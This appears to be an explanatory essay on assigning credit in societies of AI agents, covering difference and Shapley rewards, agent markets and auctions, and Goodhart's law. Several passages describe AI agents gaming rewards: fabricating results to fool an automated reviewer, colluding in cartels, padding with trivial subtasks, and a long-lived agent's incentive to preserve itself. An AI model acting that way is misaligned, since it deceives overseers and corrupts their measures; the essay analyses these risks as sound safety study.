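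Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that a second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to society, so a rule that gives it no credit directs effort better than one that rewards everyone who reaches the goal. In the example with A and B, the priority rule and the difference reward both give B nothing for repeating A's published solution, but under the priority rule A keeps the full 1, so the credit adds up to G.

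This works as long as B knows that A has finished. If both are still racing for the same solution and either is equally likely to win, B's expected credit for joining is 0.5, which is again its Shapley value and more than 0.4. The priority rule therefore works much better with a shared message board where agents announce results and work in progress.

Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2011) models researchers choosing among projects of different importance and difficulty. If the successful researchers on a project divide credit in proportion to its importance, their choices are generally not the best for the community. Kleinberg and Oren showed that a community can correct this by giving some projects more or less credit than their importance warrants, or by favouring some researchers over others. In the example, the company could let agents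 divide a credit of 0.7 for the problem worth 1. One agent would still take it, because 0.7 is more than the 0.4 from the new problem, but a second would receive only 0.35 and choose the new problem instead. The credit understates the problem's importance but gives the agents the right incentive. However, the company has to know roughly what the alternatives are worth to set this credit.

### Holmström's result on teams

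The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that exact division generally conflicts with good incentives. In his model, each member of a team chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of that work. Nobody can observe individual effort, only the joint output, and the members divide all of that output among themselves. Holmström proved that, in general, no such division makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

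Suppose ten members share the output equally, and one of them can do a job that adds 10 to the output but takes effort worth 3 to that member. The team as a whole would gain 7, but the member would receive only 1 of the extra 10 and end up 2 worse off. Giving this member a larger share means giving somebody else a smaller one. To give everyone the right incentive, the team would have to give each member the full 10, but it has only 10 to distribute. Group bonuses for teachers raise the same worry, because each teacher does all of their own extra work but affects the school's result only slightly.

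Holmström solved this by dropping the requirement that the members' shares add up to the total output. An outside owner can promise to pay the members enough to make full effort worthwhile if the output reaches the efficient level, and keep the output if it doesn't. Every member then loses a great deal if one of them slacks.

How far this applies to copies of one model depends on how the designer trains them. A training reward is not money, so the designer can give each of the ten copies the full 10 without having to fund the total of 100. If a copy's reward is G alone, nothing is subtracted for effort either. Under those conditions, Holmström's problem disappears and the noise is the only problem left.

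However, designers can bring the problem back. Computing time is expensive, so they may naturally subtract each agent's use of it from that agent's reward. If the reward is also an equal share of G, each copy faces the same calculation as each of the ten workers, 1 minus 3.

Shared weights don't prevent this if the training rule treats each copy's reward separately, even though all the copies lose if all of them slack. The usual method reinforces each copy's actions according to that copy's own reward. Doing the job lowers a copy's reward by 2, so the update makes doing the job less likely in all ten copies at once. If the algorithm instead uses the sum of all ten rewards for every action, doing the job counts as a gain of 7 and becomes more likely.

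Language models might also start with something like a reluctance to put in effort, such as a habit from earlier training of stopping once an answer looks complete. The reward can change such habits, but only slowly if it barely depends on the agent's own work.

Members of a human team may also lie about their abilities or costs. Wolpert and Tumer thought designers of artificial agents could do without mechanisms that elicit honesty, such as auctions, because the designers choose the agents' rewards themselves.

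### Choosing what a team of language models remembers

Developers have started to apply these ideas to language models, usually in groups much smaller than a hundred. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compares three ways of assigning credit in teams of three specialists that diagnose rare diseases. The specialists all run on OpenAI's GPT-5. They discuss a patient's record for up to three rounds, and then a coordinator produces a ranked list of ten diseases.

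An AI judge rates every contribution to the discussion, and the system combines that rating with a share of the team's final score. The system then takes the quarter of contributions from 30 cases with the highest combined scores and turns them into short written lessons. The agents look up relevant lessons when they work on later cases, and the method doesn't train any weights.

The simple scheme divided the team's score among the agents in proportion to the judge's ratings. The difference reward compared the team's result on a turn with the result when one agent's contribution was left blank, which came from either a rerun or a learned estimate. The Shapley scheme averaged the change in score from adding each agent over a sample of the orders in which the agents could be added. The table shows the share of cases in which the correct disease was first, among the first three, or anywhere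 in the list of ten.

| Credit scheme | Top of the list | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by judge's rating | 39% | 51% | 75% |
| Difference reward | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Shapley approximation | 35% | 49% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues say the Shapley figures were lower because the method gave steady credit to remarks that helped the discussion along, such as advice to integrate colleagues' comments coherently, and spread out the credit for the few remarks that settled a diagnosis. They recommend the difference reward as the default, and the Shapley value where fairness matters most and the budget allows it.

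The evidence for that ranking is weak. The benchmark has 2,185 cases, so sampling error alone is at least one point for each percentage, and the difference reward's lead over the simple scheme in ranking the correct disease first is no larger than that. The Shapley scheme's deficit on that measure is larger, but it comes from one model, one task and lessons from 30 cases. The choice of scheme also made little difference compared with having a team. A single GPT-5 agent ranked the correct disease first in 39% of cases, as often as the team did with the simple scheme, but included it in its list of ten in only 64%.

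### Training a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), by a team at the ride-hailing company Didi and six universities, describes SHARP, a method that trains the model's weights. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out using search and other tools. The planner and workers use the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with different prompts.

A worker's reward has three parts:

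reward = 0.9 × (team's answer is right) + 0.9 × (worker's marginal credit) + 0.1 × (share of valid tool calls)

The system computes a worker's marginal credit by masking the worker's report and having the planner answer without it. The credit is 1 if masking turns a right answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. In one example, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that made up most of modern Jewry. The planner correctly answered 92% with the worker's search result but answered 85% from memory without it, so the worker's credit was 1.

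The S in SHARP stands for Shapley, but this credit is a difference reward. It measures how the score changes when one worker is removed from the full team, and does not average over smaller teams as a Shapley value would. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get a credit of 0, as A and B did when they solved the same problem.

The model trained on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, and was tested on 200 others. It answered 47.00% correctly without the marginal credit and 50.76% with the credit computed for every worker. Giving the credit only to the planner yielded 47.60%, and only to the workers 48.00%. With 200 questions, the sampling error on each score is up to about 3.5 percentage points, so the gain on MuSiQue alone is weak evidence. Over four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, against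 30.81 for the best competing method, which gave every agent the team's result. SHARP came first on all four, which is somewhat more convincing, although its lead on one was only 0.19 points.

Computing the credit for every worker raised the time for each training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used fewer tokens to answer a question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. After training with SHARP, 12.96% of workers had a positive credit and 4.40% had a negative one. The reports of the rest, more than four fifths of workers, made no difference to whether the answer was right.

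Every method in this family has the same limit: a difference reward measures an agent's effect on G even when G is wrong. The paper classes a worker as harmful if the planner's answer counts as right only when the system masks the worker's report. In one of its examples, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal political parties did not yet exist. The scoring penalised the worker because the question was based on the false assumption that the governor belonged to a party.

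### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI froze Kimi K2.5's subagents so that it wouldn't have to work out which of them deserved credit. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and *Kimi K2.5* describes their outputs as observations from the environment, much like the results of a web search. Only one agent is learning, so its reward can be the group's result without noise from a hundred other learners. To save computing time, Moonshot AI began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

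The orchestrator's reward includes two temporary terms meant to teach it when to delegate, one for creating subagents and one for finishing subtasks. The finishing term is meant to stop the orchestrator from creating needless subagents just to collect the first reward, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The orchestrator could presumably still collect both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, which is a good reason to shrink both terms to zero before training ends.

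A limit on "critical steps" is another way to discourage padding. At each stage of a task, the system counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, then adds up the stages. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41. Adding ten more subagents with short tasks leaves the count at 41, but splitting the 40-step task evenly between two subagents reduces it to 21. The orchestrator therefore saves steps only by shortening the longest piece of work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* treats this measure as a credit signal for the orchestrator, because it distinguishes real parallel progress from padding.

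On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require long web searches, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. On Moonshot's internal benchmark of tasks suited to parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%. These comparisons show the value of the whole swarm but don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the single agent also lacked the subagents' computing time. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, according to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*. A test of the reward itself would compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same subagents and number of steps. Outsiders can't easily run the training themselves because, according to the survey, Moonshot's public documents don't contain enough detail to reproduce it.

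## Can a market among agents replace a central scorer?

A difference reward requires someone to score the group again with each agent removed in turn and decide what each one contributed. A market avoids this. Each agent buys the right to act from the agent that acted before it and sells the result to the next one. By the time the last agent earns a reward, the earlier agents have already received part of its value through these payments.

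### From Hayek's argument to the Hayek machine

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and no central authority could collect it all. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why the price rose.

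In computer scientist John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm (1985), the simple rules that make up a program pay one another. The algorithm is named after a line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. Rules whose conditions match the current situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. A rule that never receives a reward directly can still earn money if it creates a situation where another rule bids high.

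Eric Baum's 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes a program called Hayek that also changes which agents are in the market. Agents that run out of money disappear, and a new agent can establish itself only if its expected profit is higher than that of its direct competitors. The price of an agent's turn gradually becomes an estimate of the future reward from using that agent.

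Baum's later economies solved some hard puzzles. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) started with agents made of random computer code and trained them on Blocks World, where a program has to rearrange blocks to copy a given stack. The economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

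### What Chang and colleagues proved

These results didn't show that bidding leads to the best outcome for the group. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) knew of no proof that it does, so in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* they designed an auction for which they could prove something close to that.

In their model, each agent can make one fixed kind of change to the state of a task, such as moving one step to the right, and learns only how much to bid. The highest bidder acts but pays the second-highest bid, as in a Vickrey auction. An agent that values its turn at 6 should bid exactly 6, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bids 5, it may lose to a rival that bids 5.5 and miss a profit of 0.5. If it bids 7, it may have to pay 6.5 for a turn worth 6.

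The winner's profit is

profit = reward now + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later income count for less.

Under this formula, the seller receives the next state's highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If those bids are 100 and 4, the seller receives 100 and the buyer pays 4, so no agent pays the other 96. The seller then has a reason to produce that state even if it is nearly worthless. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they include at least two copies of every agent. Two copies value the turn equally, so when they bid what it is worth, the two highest bids are the same.

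They proved that such a society is in a Nash equilibrium when every agent bids the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. No agent can then gain by changing only its own bid. The highest bidder in each state is also the best agent for that state, so the society as a whole acts optimally.

The proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, that the set of agents and their abilities is fixed, that every agent has a copy, and that agents care only about their own profit. It also shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Chang and colleagues give an example of a bad one, in which one agent values a turn at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Copies put pressure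 on the first agent to lower its bid, but if the copies also bid 0, the bad equilibrium remains.

In a test where the only reward came at the end of a chain of moves, societies without copies failed to find the best route. Bids in those societies fell almost to zero when each winner paid its own bid, as in Holland's scheme, because each agent kept more by paying less. With copies, the society learned the route.

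### How Economy of Minds works

*Economy of Minds* applies Holland's payment rule and Baum's bankruptcies to language models. All its agents run on one model with frozen weights, so they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt for when to wake up and another for what to do.

1. The model checks each agent's wake-up condition against the current state of the task.
2. Among the agents whose condition holds, the one with the highest bid acts. The system breaks ties at random.
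3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner pays "the house", so that money leaves the economy.
4. These steps repeat until the task ends, and the last agent to act receives the outside reward.
5. Every agent periodically pays rent, and the system removes agents that have run out of money.
6. The system adds new agents. Some have slightly altered copies of a rich agent's prompts, and others have corrected versions of a failed or poor agent's prompts.

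The system sets the agents' bids for them. When a new agent's wake-up condition first holds, the system permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the agent wins its first auction and is guaranteed at least one trial. After training, the system freezes the population and uses the auctions only to decide which agent acts.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier work on a mathematics problem in that order. Their bids are 2, 5 and 8, and a correct answer earns 10.

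| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change if the answer is right | Change if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 or 0 | +2 | −8 |

If the answer is right, the three agents gain 8 in total, which is the reward minus the 2 paid to the house. If it is wrong, the verifier bears the whole loss, even if the planner made the mistake.

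If 60% of answers are right, the verifier earns 6 per task on average but pays 8. Starting with a wealth of 20, it lasts about ten tasks. If an equally accurate verifier then takes over with a bid of 5.5, it gains 0.5 per task on average, and the executor's gain falls from 3 to 0.5. The first verifier had paid the executor more than its work was worth, and its bankruptcy ended that overpayment.

Now suppose a better verifier joins and raises the success rate to 90%. It bids 5.6 and gains 3.4 per task, so it becomes rich and the system copies it. Each copy enters with a slightly higher bid, until bids approach 9 and leave almost no profit. The executor receives these higher bids. Its profit then attracts competitors that bid more, which passes part of the gain to the planner.

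Rent removes agents that contribute nothing. If rent is 0.2 per task, an idle agent with a wealth of 20 runs out of money after 100 tasks.

The chain needs only one attempt at each problem, so it takes less compute than a difference reward, but the market's signal is cruder. Bids are fixed, so the executor pays 5 for any plan that wakes it up, however good or bad the plan is. The planner loses money only if its plan is so poor that no agent wakes up to continue. The system depends on later agents acquiring more selective wake-up conditions, as those that accept bad work eventually go bankrupt.

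*Economy of Minds* proves that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that the same situations recur, that useful new agents keep appearing, and that an agent's average payoff in a given situation doesn't change. The last assumption is strong because each agent's income consists partly of later agents' bids, which change whenever the population changes.

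### What the experiments found

The best-known result is for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, practised on 100 problems. Each could write only a short passage per turn, about 128 tokens on average. The group's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the mean across runs was 43.9%. A single agent using the same model without those restrictions scores 51.9%, though this is an officially reported score that the team did not measure itself.

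The table separates the mean and best results where *Economy of Minds* gives both. Lower is better in the last two rows.

| Task | Mean | Best | Comparison | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent: 51.9% | Not stated |
| Finance-Agent-Bench, questions about company filings | 52.5% | 65.0% | Complete agent: 45.0% | 20 questions |
| FrontierScience-Research, open-ended science questions | 8.5% | 20.0% | Agents that share experience: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% | 20 questions |
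| Cloudcast, cost of sending data between cloud regions | 673 | 657 | A single program-improving agent: 930 | One program |
| Chip design, energy use multiplied by delay | 39.3 | – | Complete agent: 43.1; specialised method: 80.2 | 24 parts of a neural network |

The FrontierScience-Research test has 20 questions, so the 20.0% is four correct answers and the rival's 5.0% is one. The mean and best scores come from tests at different stages of training, and the best of many small tests can be high by luck. A group with a constant accuracy of 8.5% would get four or more right about 8% of the time, so the best of ten independent tests would reach 20% more than half the time. But the mean includes early stages of training, so it may understate what the finished group can do. The MATH mean of 43.9% may also be an understatement if it was calculated the same way.

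The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On Finance-Agent-Bench, the mean score fell from 52.5% to 26.0% without new agents based on failed ones, and to 33.5% without copies of rich agents. Without the auction, it fell only to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come from changing the population, although the system uses wealth to choose which agents to remove or copy. On MATH, a tenfold increase in rent, or a reward that was too large or too small, lowered the mean by 2 to 5 points.

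The Cloudcast result is harder to attribute to repeated attempts alone. A group that made as many attempts without market selection did no better than a cost of 999. The economy also used only 30 rounds of work, compared with 300 for the single program-improving agent.

These comparisons don't show whether a society is a good use of computing time. The societies in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) had 10 to 17 agents. The team still plans to compare them, at equal computing budgets, with a stronger model or with one model that works longer on each problem.

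### The outside reward still sets the goal

In Hayek's economy, the final buyers are people who spend their own money. Someone who gets bad bread can go to another baker, and millions of such decisions influence the price of flour. In the society of agents, a single reward function takes the place of all these buyers, so every payment in the chain depends on what it rewards.

Suppose the company with its hundred researchers adopts this market and pays 10 for each finding that the automated reviewer accepts. One agent makes up a striking result, a second writes it up persuasively, and a third submits it. If the reviewer accepts it, all three can profit, because the market passes credit back to exactly the agents that helped raise G. The system then copies the prompts of the richest agents. A competing chain of agents that checks the result and withdraws it earns nothing.

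The market therefore replaces the central calculation of each agent's share, but not the central score. Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) describes a market that gives each agent a motive to improve the whole system's performance, and presents this as an advantage. Whether it is desirable depends on how the designer measures performance.

### Collusion, monopoly and unpriced harm

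An agent that bids more than its work earns eventually goes bankrupt, but this protection fails if several agents work together. *Economy of Minds* shows that payments within a cartel cancel out, so the cartel survives as long as it takes in at least as much money from outsiders as it pays them.

In the chain of three, suppose the executor and verifier can set their own bids and share their money. The verifier bids 100, which goes to the executor, and the executor later gives back enough to keep the verifier solvent. Together they pay the planner 5 and receive 10 when the answer is right, so with a success rate of 60% they gain 1 per task on average. Another verifier with a 90% success rate and a bid of 8 never gets a turn because it is always outbid.

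In Chang and colleagues' auction, competition between copies is supposed to push bids up to what a turn is worth, but the copies can collude to keep bids low. Suppose two copies value a turn at 6, but both bid 1 and take turns winning. Each winner pays 1 and keeps a profit of 5, while the agent that prepared the work receives 1 instead of 6, which leaves less credit to pass back to earlier agents. Copies of one language model might find this arrangement easily, because they tend to reason in the same way.

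The experiments don't test this, since the system sets the bids. In a test of monopoly, the team added a generalist with all four financial research tools to a group of specialists with one tool each. The generalist's lineage grew briefly around the eleventh task and then shrank to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had filled up with general precautions, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise. This is mildly reassuring about broad access to tools, but the generalist was not trying to dominate the market.

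Results from other simulated markets are less encouraging. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes language-model sellers that fell into a destructive price spiral, and a market in which one dishonest operator ran several seller identities with separate reputations. Bankruptcy is a weak penalty for such an operator, who can return under another name. Additional training produced agents that avoided these failures in the simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that some models were easier for others to manipulate, and that performance gaps between models widened as the market became more complex. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) includes a proof of resistance to some forms of collusion, but coordinated bidding and shifting coalitions remain open problems.

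A market can also do damage even when everyone in it behaves honestly. Suppose the three agents earn 10 by running experiments that overload a shared server, which causes other chains to lose rewards worth 12. All three agents can profit even though G falls by 2. A difference reward would include this loss, but neither it nor the market would include harm outside G, such as pollution from generating the experiments' electricity. The company could charge for server time or emissions, but someone outside the market would have to set the price.

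### Proposals to design agent markets deliberately

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider much larger markets, in which agents belonging to many different owners trade with one another. They expect such markets to emerge without planning and to be closely connected to the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and they worry that a similar failure among AI agents could spread just as quickly.

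Tomašev and colleagues recommend building a "sandbox economy" with controlled connections to the outside economy. It might have its own currency, with limits on exchange into ordinary money. Credit would pass back along chains of agents, much as in the bucket brigade algorithm. Each user's agents could start with equal budgets for bidding on shared computing time or data, so that rich users couldn't just outbid poor ones. They acknowledge that more capable agents might still gain more resources by bidding more skilfully.

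They also propose "mission economies", in which rewards direct agents towards a public goal such as addressing climate change. This would require people to agree on the goal first, ideally through a democratic process. They accept that agents might hack the rewards, and cite critics of earlier mission-based policies who warn that success at one mission can harm another. For example, environmental rules could hold back growth in poorer countries.

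For oversight, they suggest automated monitors that can freeze suspicious transactions, a tamper-proof record of what agents do, and human review of difficult cases. The law could treat a coordinated group of agents as one responsible entity, as it treats a corporation. They recommend small pilots first, such as a market that manages a university campus's energy grid.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adopts this approach and makes market design the first of several layers of protection. It calls for separating the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with monitored channels for whatever passes in or out. It also recommends starting with narrow prototypes, because a market needs some outside contact to be useful, and each connection brings back some of the risk.

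*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that market designs optimise how efficiently resources are allocated, and argues that a designer who pays a long-lived agent must also limit its incentives to game the metric and to preserve itself. The paper's proposal covers one agent with one employer, but the argument applies to markets too. An efficient market would direct more computing time to the chain that fools the reviewer, because that chain can pay the most for it.

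Control over the boundary also depends on who runs the market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single party decides how closely a worldwide agent economy is connected to the human one, so isolating it would require many governments and firms to cooperate. A company that runs a hundred agents on its own servers can decide what they may connect to and stop the auctions while it checks a sample of the accepted findings.

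## Why does a measure come apart from what it measures when it is optimised?

Difference rewards and auctions make a society of agents better at raising G, but raising G does not necessarily raise V. Economists encountered this problem long before anyone rewarded AI agents.

In 1970 Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett studied whether the quantity of money in Britain predicted output and prices. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reports that their first results suggested a fairly stable relationship. Central banks then began to set targets for money growth, and the relationships broke down. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart explained that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities central banks had targeted. He therefore remarked, as a humorous aside at a 1975 conference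 in Sydney, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in 1976. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples, which *Campbell's Law* retells, is a police force whose superiors judge it by the proportion of crimes it solves. Officers may put off recording a complaint until they have solved it, or offer suspects a deal for confessing to crimes they did not commit. These practices make the indicator less accurate and the police work worse.

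The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made this wording well known in 1997, though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits it to Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, it is too strong, because some measures remain useful as targets. Whether a measure remains useful depends on why it differs from the goal.

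### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, explains some of them in more detail.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the company tests new training methods from its hundred researchers, each in a short run. The method with the best result is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky run.

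In extremal Goodhart, the correlation between the measure and the goal holds in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Methods that speed up a one-hour test usually also speed up a month of training. But when the agents search for ever faster one-hour results, they find methods that make a model learn very quickly for an hour and then stop improving. Hardly any of the methods that led the company to trust the test behaved this way. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

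Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful research agents may read more of their colleagues' notes and produce sounder findings, so findings that cite many notes tend to be sound. If the company starts to reward citations, the agents can add more of them without being any more careful.

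Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the proxy. For example, a research agent might work out that the automated reviewer never reruns code and accepts any claim with a convincing table of results, and then make up the table. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its experiments to capture this mechanism because its models weren't capable enough, and it cautioned against extrapolating the results to models that are. Experiments with research agents have since found real cases.

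The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Averaging ten runs of the one-hour test removes most of the luck, but it doesn't reveal that a method fails after two hours, and it does nothing about an invented table.

### Picking the best of many candidates

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let

G = V + E

where V is the true value of a method and E is the error in its score. Suppose V and E are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agents submit n methods, and the company adopts the one with the highest G.

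The variances of independent quantities add, so G has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, about 2.2 for 10 candidates and 4.6 for 1,000.

V and E have the same distribution and are weighted equally in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.1 with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000. The more candidates the company compares, the further the winner's true value falls below its score, but the company still gets a better method from 1,000 candidates than from 10. With a perfect measure, the best of 1,000 would be worth 3.2, so the error reduces the value of the chosen method by about 30%.

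If the variances are a for V and b for the error, and their covariance is c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that under strong selection

expected V ≈ G × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half. If the error's standard deviation is 2, then b = 4 and only a fifth of the winner's score comes from V. The proof assumes that V varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. But for normal distributions, the fraction is positive whenever G and V were positively correlated before selection, so more selection never makes V fall.

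G does become worse at distinguishing among the best candidates. In the example, the correlation between G and V is 0.71 over all methods but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because their scores are close together while their true values still vary. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because V keeps increasing even as the correlation goes to zero.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four types to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this example, the company only has to halve every score, which doesn't change which method wins but can change whether the winner is worth adopting. If switching methods costs 3, a method that scores 4.6 looks worth adopting, but its expected value is only 2.3. When some tests are noisier than others, the correction can also change the ranking. A score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 1 implies an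 expected value of 2, while a score of 5 with an error of standard deviation 2 implies only 1.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. A draw from a standard normal exceeds 6 about once in a billion times. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, so occasional values are far larger than the rest. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large.

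Suppose one submission in a thousand triggers a bug in the company's scoring program. The bug adds at least 100 points, and occasionally millions, regardless of the method's true value. If any submission triggers the bug, the one that gains the most points from it almost always wins. The winner's true value is then 0 on average, the same as for a method picked at random.

| Candidates | Winner's V without the bug | Chance that the bug occurs | Winner's V with the bug |
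|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

As selection increases, the winner's V first rises and then loses all it had gained, even though its G keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Suppose V and the error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the company keeps only methods whose G is above some threshold and raises that threshold without limit, their expected V returns to the average of all methods. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, expected V rises without limit.

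*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that V can also become negatively correlated with G among the top scorers when V is between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. A worthless method needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and a power-law error that is large enough to pass tends to exceed the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum. In one case with a threshold of 10, the methods that pass have an average G of 16.7 if their V is 0 and 16.0 if their V is 1. The company would then do better to pick the lowest scorer above the threshold than the highest.

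This model gives a rough rule for how selective the company can safely be. If G and V have a correlation of 0.9, the company should keep at least about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it can keep as few as the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are much stricter than most users of metrics would expect, but they depend on the power-law error and on V having a maximum. With normal errors, the company could safely be far more selective.

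The result reverses when V has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both V and the error follow power laws and V's tail is sufficiently heavier, G tracks V closely among the highest scores, with a correlation that approaches 1. This may be good news for research if a few discoveries are worth thousands of ordinary ones, but not if an exploit can raise the score even more than a great discovery can.

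These results assume that the error is independent of V, which is doubtful for research agents. An agent with real data can report only the effect it found, but an agent that makes up its data can report any effect, so worthless findings may have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with this kind of dependence where V falls without limit as G rises, even though the error averages zero at every level of V. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when the error depends on V, the weight of its tail is not enough to predict the outcome.

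El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user. They generated 100,000 versions and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's preferences. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest measured score had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. The model is very simple, and they present it as suggestive rather than as evidence of what happens in practice.

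To see how heavy the tails are in real systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs trained on human ratings to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. That is reassuring about those two models, but the errors are probably not independent of quality, and samples of random or ordinary text are poor evidence of what an agent might find by searching for a weakness.

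### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to avoid tails by finding a proxy G that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from V. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable, and any other proxy hackable. If G is unhackable, raising expected G can never lower expected V.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot's only options are sets of rooms to clean. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but a plan with a higher proxy score is never worse for the owner than one with a lower score.

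That changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the second proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot instead cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise, its expected score falls to 0.9, but its expected value to the owner rises to 1.8. The policy that is worse for the owner therefore gets the higher proxy score.

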